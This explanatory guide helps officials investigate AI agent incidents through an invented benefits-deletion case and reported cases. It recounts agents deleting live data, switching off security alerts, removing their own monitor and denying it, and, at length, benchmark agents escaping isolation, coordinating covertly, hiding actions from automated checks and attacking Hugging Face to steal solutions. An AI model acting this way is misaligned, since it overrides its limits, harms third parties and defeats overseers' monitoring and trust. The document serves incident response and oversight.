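# Explaining an AI system's behaviour to officials during an incident

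## What does it mean to explain an AI system's behaviour to an official?

When an AI system causes harm or acts without permission, officials have to decide whether to shut it down and, later, whether to let it run again. These officials, who may be regulators, ministers, emergency managers or public investigators, did not build the system and often have to act before its makers have explained anything. Explaining a system's behaviour after the event draws on digital forensics, accident investigation and interpretability, the study of the numbers inside a model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) calls this work AI forensics and describes a young field that still lacks the standards, tools and trained investigators that disk forensics has.

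### An invented incident

In an invented case, a public agency pays housing benefit, and every night an AI agent deletes duplicate files from its case database and prepares the next payment run. One Wednesday morning, staff find that the agent has deleted the files of 31,000 eligible households. Payments go out on Friday. The company that made the model does not answer its emergency number, and the agent is still running. The minister has until noon to decide whether to switch it off. If she does, staff will have to prepare Friday's payments by hand, and many households will get their money late.

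The core of the system is a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights. The company set these by training the model on a huge collection of texts and tasks, while a program repeatedly adjusted the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to the ones the company wanted. When the model handles a particular input, such as the agency's list of files, it computes further numbers called activations. These disappear almost at once unless someone has arranged beforehand to save them.

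A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it repeatedly carries out the actions specified in that text and feeds the results back to the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this software the harness, while other writers call it scaffolding. Each action, such as searching a database or running a command that deletes files, is a tool call. A transcript records one run, including the instructions, the tool calls and their results. It may also contain the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or an action.

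The developer is the company that trained the model, and the deployer is the agency that put the system to use. Other firms often stand between them. On 24 April 2026 an agent wiped the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running on a model from Anthropic, and the data was stored with a cloud provider called Railway. If an official had asked "the company" for an explanation, that could have meant PocketOS, Cursor's maker, Anthropic or Railway.

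### Four kinds of explanation

The minister wants to know why the agent deleted the files. She could mean any of four things.

The official may want to know what the system did, for example that at 02:14 the agent used an administrator's password to issue a single deletion command against the live database. Staff can find this in the transcript and check it against the database's own log.

The official may want to know what conditions triggered the behaviour. On Tuesday afternoon, a technician had copied a second office's files into the database, so 31,000 households appeared twice. The agent had a standing instruction to delete duplicates, and it deleted both copies. Staff can test whether the duplicates triggered the deletion by rerunning the agent on a spare copy of the database, several times with the second office's files and several times without, and checking when the deletion recurs.

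The mechanism is whatever happened inside the model. Its activations may have carried some trace of the difference between a spare copy and an original without affecting the command, or they may have carried no such trace. Nobody can determine which without the weights.

The behaviour originated earlier, in training, when the developer may have rewarded the model for clearing every item on a list and seldom penalised it for clearing too much. To establish this, an investigator needs access to the training data and, in practice, to the people who chose it.

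The biologist Niko Tinbergen made a similar division in 1963, when he separated four questions about why an animal behaves as it does. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates them for AI as development, mechanism, evolution and function. Development and mechanism correspond to origin and mechanism in the agency's case. Evolution concerns the incentives that shaped today's models, and function concerns the purpose a machine serves. A minister with one morning to decide can leave those two aside. She needs an account of one event, and a developer's brochure on how its model works in general would not help her much. Ward makes the same point about accident investigation in *Interpretability requirements*. Investigators need a "local" explanation of why the system made a particular decision, while designers mostly want the overall logic of the model.

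Some everyday phrases describe events but sound like explanations of the mechanism. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists "cognitive errors" among the causes of incidents, such as failing to notice an input or to grasp its significance. It defines these as flaws observable in outputs and behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind. So an investigator who writes that the agent "misunderstood the word duplicate" has summarised the events but found out nothing about the mechanism.

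Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make it reveal confidential data. They note that Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Both explanations are consistent with the leak, and blocking such emails would have prevented it under either.

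The minister is often in the same position. Once she knows the events and the trigger, she has more options than leaving the agent on or switching it off. Without knowing the mechanism or the origin, she can order the agency to take away the agent's power to delete, remove the second office's files, restore the lost files from backup and let Friday's payments go ahead under human supervision.

In the founder's account of the PocketOS deletion, reported in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a mismatched credential, tried to fix the problem, and used an access key to delete live data. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its interface for software carried out the same command immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. The fix required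 changes only to Railway's own software, and it also protects customers against other agents and careless humans.

Sometimes an account of the events and their trigger does not explain enough. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a scenario in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm suspects a corrupted document in the store that the assistant consults, but the document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. Using its own data, the developer traces the steering to poisoned examples in a late round of training. The events alone would justify an official in suspending the assistant, but not in letting it resume, because it would still steer clients towards the fraudulent product after the transactions were blocked and the document removed. An official who recognises that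 suspending a system requires less explanation than resuming it can act early without claiming to know more than she does.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Staff at the agency could also ask the agent why it deleted the files, and it would give a fluent answer. When the PocketOS founder asked, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". This reads like a confession, but it may not describe what caused the deletion.

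Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supply the standard terms. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the model's output, and it can be either without being the other. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the defendant's liberty is at stake.

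People can't tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Even an explanation shown to help its users may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give a fictional example in which a tool highlights the words that supposedly led a model to its answer. The tool highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the tool than without it because the better-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any of its answers.

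An investigator can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause. If an explanation identifies certain words as decisive, researchers erase them and see whether the output changes. At the agency, suppose the agent's explanation is that it deleted the files because each had a "duplicate" label. Staff can remove the labels from the spare database and replay the run. If the agent still deletes the files, the explanation was at best incomplete. If it leaves them alone, the explanation has passed one test but has not been proven. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation always simplifies. They propose asking whether it is faithful enough for a given kind of case.

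*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) found no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is faithful, and argued that language models' self-explanations are plausible "by default" because of the way developers train them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results vary by task and model. If a developer assures an official that an explanation is faithful, the official should ask which test it passed. The agency should also be careful about repeating the agent's answer to the public as fact. *Risks of Gen AI*, a guide for Australian organisations by the law firm KWM, warns that explanations that do not reflect how a model reached its decision may breach consumer law's ban on misleading conduct.

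### What each level of access can support

The explanations an official can get depend on what she can access. Different parties usually have access to different evidence. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the victim, the developer and outside researchers each explained the incident from different evidence. The levels for the agency are as follows.

| Access | What it would mean at the agency | Explanation it can support |
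|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The gaps in the database, the time of the deletion, any messages the agent sent | Part of the events |
| Records | Transcript, instructions, settings, database logs | The events in full, and a likely trigger |
| Ability to run the system | The same version of the agent, working on a spare database | A trigger that staff have tested |
| Weights | The model's numbers, plus computers and specialists to study them | Some of the mechanism |
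| Training data and staff | The developer's data, its internal test results and the people who made the choices | Sometimes the origin |

An official who has only the system's outputs can show that harm occurred and perhaps that it follows a pattern. The regulator in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scenario starts from this position and cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what somebody fed into it.

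Records can quickly point to a likely cause of an AI system's behaviour. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. Anyone able to compare the old and new prompts would have found a likely cause without access to the model's weights.

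Opinions differ on how much an outsider can learn by running a system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to run it as the minimum for a useful audit, because it yields concrete evidence about that system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, stress its limits. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and if they see only the final output, they cannot distinguish what the model did from what a filter around it did. This objection has less force for an official after an incident than for an auditor, since the official already knows at least one input that led to harm and can start from there. She has more reason to worry that the version she can test is not the one involved in the incident. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scenario, the regulator learns that the developer has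 already updated the model, so its tests are run on a system that may differ from the one that caused the harm.

Investigators with access to a model's weights can use interpretability methods to study the mechanism behind its behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise them to treat the results as indications, not proof of cause, because in large models these methods are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. Even complete access may not reveal the origin of a behaviour. OpenAI had the data, weights and staff to investigate why an update of 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, it could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

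An official who reads further will meet the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but sources disagree about what grey-box means. Casper and colleagues use it to mean a partial view of the model's internals, such as some of its activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean access to logs, prompts and transcripts, with no view of the internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box", along with training data and source code. If a developer offers "grey-box access", it makes sense to ask for a list of what that includes.

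The levels are not strictly ordered either. If a developer has published a model's weights, an official can have the weights but none of the transcripts. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, add that outsiders lack expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure, without which weights are of little use. They argue that one kind of access can partly substitute for another, so good documentation and enough computing power for systematic tests may make up for a restricted view of the model.

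Their own cases suggest that documentation is the weaker substitute. FST, a program for analysing DNA evidence, left certain weakly informative parts of the DNA out of its calculation. This was not apparent from its documentation, and outsiders discovered it only when they audited the source code under a court order. The omission later turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

### Three ways a developer can be absent

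"The developer is unavailable" can describe three quite different situations, and they leave the official with different evidence and different reasons to wait.

Officials may not know who developed an AI system, or may know but be unable to reach the developer. On 17 June 2026, AI agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, apparently looking for school statistics, and made a crude attempt to get round the site's filters. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported this to the department on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), which draws on BleepingComputer's reporting, says Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics resembled earlier activity that others had traced to the company. Transluce also could not tell what some of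 the requests were for without knowing more about the agents and their goals. The department found no sign of any effect on its services. If there had been damage, it could have blocked the traffic, but it could not have read the agents' transcripts or switched them off.

The housing agency is better placed because it is the deployer and holds the records. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system must inform the provider, roughly the organisation that developed the system. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it must report the incident to the authorities itself, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. The article applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

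A second possibility is that the developer responds but discloses little, or takes months to respond. All the evidence still exists, so waiting may be worthwhile if the developer preserves it. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outsiders' access to leading AI systems depends largely on the developer's discretion. Going to court is not a quick remedy. Cen and colleagues describe a trap in which the party that wants access must first show why it needs the evidence, but cannot show this without the evidence. They examined 24 proceedings over the source code of TrueAllele, another DNA program, and found that courts declined to compel disclosure in 21. An agency that bought its system faces a further obstacle if a citizen sues it, because the developer is not a party to the case and has stronger protection against compelled disclosure.

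Finally, the developer may be defunct or abroad. If it has gone bankrupt, waiting gains nothing. Once its servers shut down, a model that ran on them can't be run again to replay the incident. An agency that runs published weights on its own machines can still test the system and hire specialists to examine its internal workings, but the staff who knew about its training have dispersed. A foreign developer may still have everything an investigation needs and be willing to help, but an official's orders may not bind it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the training, hosting, deployment and evidence can each be in a different jurisdiction, so a minister may need help from several governments to obtain the records of what a system did in one night.

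## Which questions must be answered in the first hours, and which can wait?

The minister has until noon, but much of the evidence described so far takes days or months to obtain. She does not need most of it by noon, because it bears on later decisions. The table lists an official's decisions in the order they usually fall due. The times are rough estimates and assume that the agency kept its records and can reach its own technicians.

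| Decision | Question | Evidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to step in | Is it still happening? | Database log, list of running jobs | Minutes |
| Which passwords and keys to cancel | What can it reach? | The agent's accounts, keys and tools | An hour or two |
| How to stop it | Can staff stop it safely? | Unfinished jobs, backups, people able to take over | A morning |
| Whom to alert | Which system was it? | Version and settings, or network traces if the victim is an outsider | Minutes for the deployer, weeks or months for an outsider |
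| Whether others should suspend use | Who else is exposed? | A tested trigger, lists of customers with the same model or tool | Days |
| Whether to let it run again | Will it recur? | Replays with the new safeguards in place | Weeks |
| What to change in the model | Why did it happen? | Weights, training data, the developer's staff | Weeks to never |
| Whom to hold to account | Who is responsible? | Instructions, permissions, approvals, contracts | Months |

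### The first hours

Staff can check the database's own log to see whether the deletions are continuing. If the agent's account has deleted anything since 02:14, the damage is growing. Staff can act on this before they know the cause or the full sequence of events.

US guidance takes the same approach. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also suit deployers. "Super intelligence" here means AI. A recent executive order directs US agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitoring software that has gone down or been tampered with, according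 to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Staff can observe all of these without knowing why they happened.

Next, staff need a list of the agent's passwords and access keys. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays a sponsored article by a specialist at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security. He argues that the first question in any incident is whose credentials the agent used, and that the reason comes later. His employer profits from that view, but it is practical because only the issuer can cancel a key that an agent has stored, so a stolen key keeps working after staff switch the agent off.

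Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window does not reliably stop it. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that such an instruction is of little use while the agent can still use its tools. It recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. At the agency, staff should cancel the agent's database password and watch the log for further activity. They should also check what the agent left unfinished. If it has written half of Friday's payment file, somebody has to keep that file from going to the bank.

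How staff stop the agent affects what investigators can learn later. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends cancelling credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, freezing queued work and taking a snapshot of the agent's working environment. Staff should then preserve the logs, the conversation history, the documents the agent retrieved and its memory. Wiping the server would also stop the agent, but it would destroy the evidence needed for every later row of the table.

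In this case, waiting for a better explanation could do more harm than stopping the agent. A needless stop would make payments late, but if the minister waits and the agent deletes the backups, the files may be gone for good. Stopping is riskier when people depend on a system from minute to minute. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), which covers far larger catastrophes, warns that cutting off power to contain an AI system could disable life support equipment. An official needs to know more about who depends on such a system before she stops it, but she can still leave the cause for later.

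### The first days

The agency knows which system it was running and can read the version from its settings. It should record the version at once, since the developer may replace it. An outside victim may have to wait much longer to learn which system and version were involved. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that an OpenAI agent, on a task about public healthcare spending, broke into an Australian Medicare statistics service on 18 June 2026. The Australian government has criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it. In the Hugging Face case, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect it until 19 July, according to the newsletter AND Magazine's *Part 2*.

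A victim cannot ask anyone to stop the agents until it knows which system attacked it. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a deployer can disable the affected application, while a provider can cut off access to the model, return to an earlier version or restrict what its agents can do. Only the provider can protect every customer at once, so an official should contact the provider as soon as she has the system's name and version, even if she has no theory of what went wrong.

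Before asking other agencies to suspend their agents, she needs some idea of the trigger. If the merged files caused the deletion, the warning concerns offices that have merged databases. If an overnight update caused it, every customer with that version is exposed. She can't infer much from other agencies having had no trouble. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and agents took unauthorised actions against real people or projects in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary products. But if a fault appeared at that rate and runs were independent, an agency running its agent once a night would still have about a 65 per cent chance of going five nights in a row without the fault.

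While the trigger is uncertain, the official can ask other agencies to remove their AI agents' permission to delete files, which is less disruptive than suspending the agents entirely. Waiting a few days to test the trigger makes the warning more precise but leaves those agencies exposed.

### The later weeks

The reason for the behaviour can take longest to establish, even for the developer. tv3.lt's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną* reports on two incidents inside OpenAI in October 2026. On 3 October, an agent told not to send messages through a workplace chat app switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed the tool that monitored it while copying code, then denied to a programmer that it had done so. OpenAI said it had no convincing explanation yet, and was still trying to work out whether the models had followed instructions too zealously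 or had some tendency to avoid oversight. The answer matters for the remedy, because clearer instructions might correct excessive zeal but would be a poor defence against a model that tends to evade monitoring.

An official can sometimes let a system resume before anyone has established the cause of an incident, provided that the new safeguards work whatever the cause was. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says that US agencies recommend three steps before a restart. Organisations should rebuild from verified copies, check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and show that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. The agencies also advise recording the remaining risk that the organisation has accepted. Replays take time when a fault is intermittent. If the fault occurred at the rate seen in the British tests, staff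 would need 36 clean runs before the chance of a still-faulty system passing them all fell below 5 per cent.

Responsibility often depends more on people's decisions than on the mechanism behind the AI's behaviour. Investigators will want to know who gave the agent an administrator's password and who decided that a mass deletion needed no approval. These questions can wait for months if somebody preserves the records now. Legal reporting deadlines may arrive sooner, so a first report may have to leave the cause blank.

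### A framework for sorting causes

Staff still need a way to organise their guesses. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They draw on an aviation method that traces an accident from a crew's error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation.

System factors are problems in how people built the agent, and they stay the same across uses. They can be in the training data and feedback, the learning methods that adjusted the weights, the system prompt or the harness. Contextual factors are problems specific to one use. The task may be vague or contradictory, the tools may be faulty or too powerful, and the information may be missing, wrong or malicious.

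Cognitive errors, a term that describes only the agent's visible behaviour, can occur at any of four steps. At the agency, the agent might have missed the field that names the office (observation), or found the field but treated two offices' records as duplicates (understanding). It might have deleted files when it could have asked a clerk (decision-making), or made a sound plan but then run a command that removed too much (action execution).

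The cognitive error is closest to the harm, but it arises from system and contextual factors. A single incident can therefore have a cause in each category, and different people may be able to fix each one. Some factors fit more than one category, and Ezell and colleagues advise putting a factor wherever it best helps to find a remedy.

They match these causes to three classes of information. Activity logs record every input and output of the model and the software around it, with times. System documentation and access covers versions, settings, change logs, training methods and access to the system itself for a rerun. Tool information includes what each tool could do, the agent's permissions, the tool's state and any errors.

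Change logs help identify only system factors, while users' instructions, outside documents and tool information help identify only contextual ones. The model's reasoning text, its responses and actions, and details such as timestamps are the only records that help identify system factors, contextual factors and the agent's own errors. An agency that has lost its transcripts can still investigate a faulty tool, but it has little chance of finding the step where the agent went wrong.

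These records may soon be deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, stored nothing for some approved customers. The minister should therefore ask the developer on Wednesday to preserve the logs, even if nobody will read them for weeks.

The framework produces hypotheses, which investigators must then test. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that regulators may lack the expertise to apply it.

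### Rival causes at the housing agency

On Wednesday morning, staff have not yet connected the deletion with the second office's files. At least five explanations fit what they know.

- The instruction to delete duplicates did not cover households with records from two offices. The wording and Tuesday's import log would point to this. Staff should take out the second office's files and rewrite the instruction.
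- Somebody planted a command in a document that the agent read. To find it, staff need the full text that reached the model, since a list of file names won't show it. They should isolate the document, treat the case as an attack and warn others who receive files from the same source.
- The agent's command named one copy of each file, and the database tool removed both. Staff can check by comparing the command in the transcript with the database's log. If so, the tool needs repair, and its other users are at risk whatever AI model they run.
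- A supplier changed the model or the harness overnight. Version numbers from Monday's and Tuesday's runs would reveal the change. The agency should go back to the older version, and the supplier should alert its customers.
- Training left the model prone to clearing too much. The agency holds no record that can test this, so it should keep deletion rights away from the model until the developer or outside specialists have looked into it.

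Staff should start with the quick checks. They can compare the command with the database log and look up the version numbers within an hour, while searching everything the agent read may take days.

More than one explanation may be true at once. For example, a vague instruction would have done less damage if the agent had lacked an administrator's password. Removing the agent's ability to delete and restoring the backup make sense under all five explanations, but they are not always enough. If an attacker has copied the password, staff must also change it.

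### What a report on an agent should add

Ezell and colleagues did not design their framework for attacks on agents. For these, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, recommends that a security report also record everything an agent reads from and writes to its memory, who delegated each task and with what permissions, where one component trusts another, and the messages agents send each other.

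The cleaning agent's memory matters because an attacker could plant a false note in it on Monday that leads to a deletion on Tuesday night. Tuesday's transcript would show only an agent acting on its own notes. The record of delegation matters if another agent gave the cleaning agent its task, because the fault may lie with whoever started the chain.

Pustozerova and colleagues also separate the tools an agent could use from those it did use, and the autonomy its designers intended from the autonomy it had during the incident. For example, the agency's manual may require a clerk to approve every mass deletion, even though a technician switched off that step months ago.

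They describe their scheme as preliminary, and it rests on expert opinion and has not been tried on real incidents. It would also create large stores of sensitive data, and an attacker might provoke an incident to force a company to disclose secrets in its report. Fuller logs would not settle every dispute either. Pustozerova and colleagues caution that people and agents act together in these incidents, so there may be no single true account of what happened.

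### Acting on a partial explanation

Officials have a strong case for acting early when a measure is reversible and would work under most of the competing explanations. If the minister waited to learn why the agent deleted the files before acting, she probably still wouldn't have an answer by Friday.

Her first guess risks becoming the official account. Suppose she announces at noon that hackers did it. Technicians spend the week looking for an intruder, the agency buys better filters for incoming documents, and nobody examines Tuesday's import. The agent gets its deletion rights back and deletes another set of files the next time two offices merge. By then, people who defended the first account in public have reasons to keep defending it. The developer is also biased, since it would rather blame the customer's instructions than its own training.

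Official categories can add to the pressure to name a cause. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise human oversight or the limits on its task, and that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. They count actions that result from a planted command as directed, so whoever applies the label must already know whether there was an attacker. The BeyondTrust specialist objects that investigators seldom know this while all they have is an identity, its permissions and a list of actions. Eurasia Review defends the distinction because different causes may need different investigations even when the results look alike. That is a good reason to draw the distinction after some investigation, but it doesn't justify demanding it on the first morning.

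The distinction can still affect how cautious the early measures should be. Gruetzemacher favours, for accidents, automatic circuit-breakers designed for a quick reset, but he wants deliberate escalation with continued checks when a system actively works around its controls. He warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings the original danger back. His scenarios are extreme, but the minister can take the same precaution. Staff should keep the old password cancelled and continue watching the logs until they have ruled out both an attacker and a model that evades controls.

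She can act on a guess without announcing it as a finding. Her noon statement could say that the agency's AI agent deleted the files of 31,000 households overnight, that staff have removed its permission to delete files, that nobody yet knows why it deleted them, and that she will report again at five o'clock. Staff should keep all five explanations on their internal list, with the evidence that would rule out each one and the name of the person looking for it.

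## What can be reconstructed from records of what the system did?

The housing agency has a single transcript from one night, which a technician can read in a morning. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, investigators had thousands of logged actions and transcripts from more than a thousand agents to examine. The victim, the developer and the outside researchers published accounts that agree closely on what happened but not on why.

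The intrusion began during a test in which OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specific flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof, which an automated scorer checked. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet, but they found a way to reach it and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

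### The victim's logs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 events to work out how the intruder got in, which credentials it touched and which of its activity was a decoy. The company concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish.

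Hugging Face could not tell from the log which model the agents ran on. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download). Both guesses were wrong, as most of the agents were running on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. By its own estimate, this took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems. A public investigator who sends attack logs to a commercial model during an incident, when delay is most harmful, may get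 the same refusal.

A fuller timeline followed on 27 July, according to Elastic, a security software company. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of the new detail came from a computer outside Hugging Face that belonged to a cloud provider's customer. The agents had taken over this machine and launched the attack from it. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the machine while fighting off the intrusion.

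The agents had full control of the machine, so they could have altered anything on it, including these logs. Hugging Face therefore compared the logs with records from its own platform. An action recorded in both is much better supported than one recorded only in a log the attacker could edit.

The timeline also gives a motive, which the first disclosure did not. Hugging Face inferred that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions, which they expected to find there. By then OpenAI had named its models and the test, so Hugging Face was no longer working from its logs alone. The best support in its own records is that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark.

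### The developer's records

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at a third company.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the address of one of OpenAI's servers. An official with a victim's logs could look for such matches between companies' records sooner by sending the server addresses and account names in the logs to the large developers and asking each to search its records.

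Until 20 July there was a serious risk of wrong attribution, because the disclosure of 16 July did not rule out that the model had come from a Chinese company. Schneier says that if it had, this would have been an international crisis.

OpenAI delayed even though it had records of the agents' activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal store of software packages as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity brought the package store down on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

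The developer could also compare agents that misbehaved with agents that did not. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 per cent. Yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. These are correlations, but both suggest that agents looked for another way to pass because they had an impossible task and plenty of time.

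OpenAI examined the training runs to find where the behaviour came from. It found that cheating had increased during training and had sometimes been rewarded. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI also found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, and that this too had earned rewards.

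Only the developer could have supplied this part of the explanation, and officials have little means of checking it. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings, but the independent researchers OpenAI invited did not study the training or check the company's claim that its product safeguards would have caught most of the dangerous actions. That claim rests on what OpenAI calls preliminary experiments, and the company has an obvious interest in it.

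### Seven agreed questions

The third account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had about 1,300 transcripts, with chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free model use that they value at about $400,000.

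METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance. In the answers below, words such as "hoped" are shorthand for what an agent wrote in its reasoning.

| Question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release? | An unreleased research model (about 95 per cent of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model with its cybersecurity filters off (about 5 per cent) |
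| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks, with a rule to use only the intended flaw; later, requests from other agents |
| What did they do, and in what order? | Set up the main message board on 8 July, found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, broke in on 11 July; most stopped running early on 12 July |
| What was their reasoning? | Most hoped to learn about the scorer, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task |
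| Did they conceal what they did? | Often from automated checks, seldom from people |
| Did they work together? | Yes: about 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes: impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat |

OpenAI asked for the last question. It invites an answer that partly blames the test, although OpenAI's own figures on unsolved tasks support that answer.

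The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how good its investigation was. An official deciding whether to let such a system run again would need answers to most of these questions.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what the researchers published, and it let them quote only thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions,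 but they stand by their findings.

Finally, the team could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and locked away its weights in late July, and told the team that its own researchers could not use the model either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant the team could not change one condition and see whether the agents would still have attacked.

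### What the accounts agree on

The two reports' timelines match well. According to OpenAI, the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July and ran their first command there at 16:07. Wijk and colleagues put these events at around 04:40 and around 16:00. They had to estimate the times because their transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened. The reports differ on smaller details, such as how many Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. OpenAI says 14, while the researchers mention two, and neither report explains the difference.

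To Hugging Face, the attack looked like the work of a single system. The first disclosure describes a framework that ran a swarm, and the later timeline refers to "the agent" in the singular. But the message board showed hundreds of separate agents, each with its own task, that had found each other by accident. They handed out assignments, shared stolen credentials and passed notes to successors when their time ran out. No person had assembled this team, but an official with only the victim's logs might have spent weeks looking for one.

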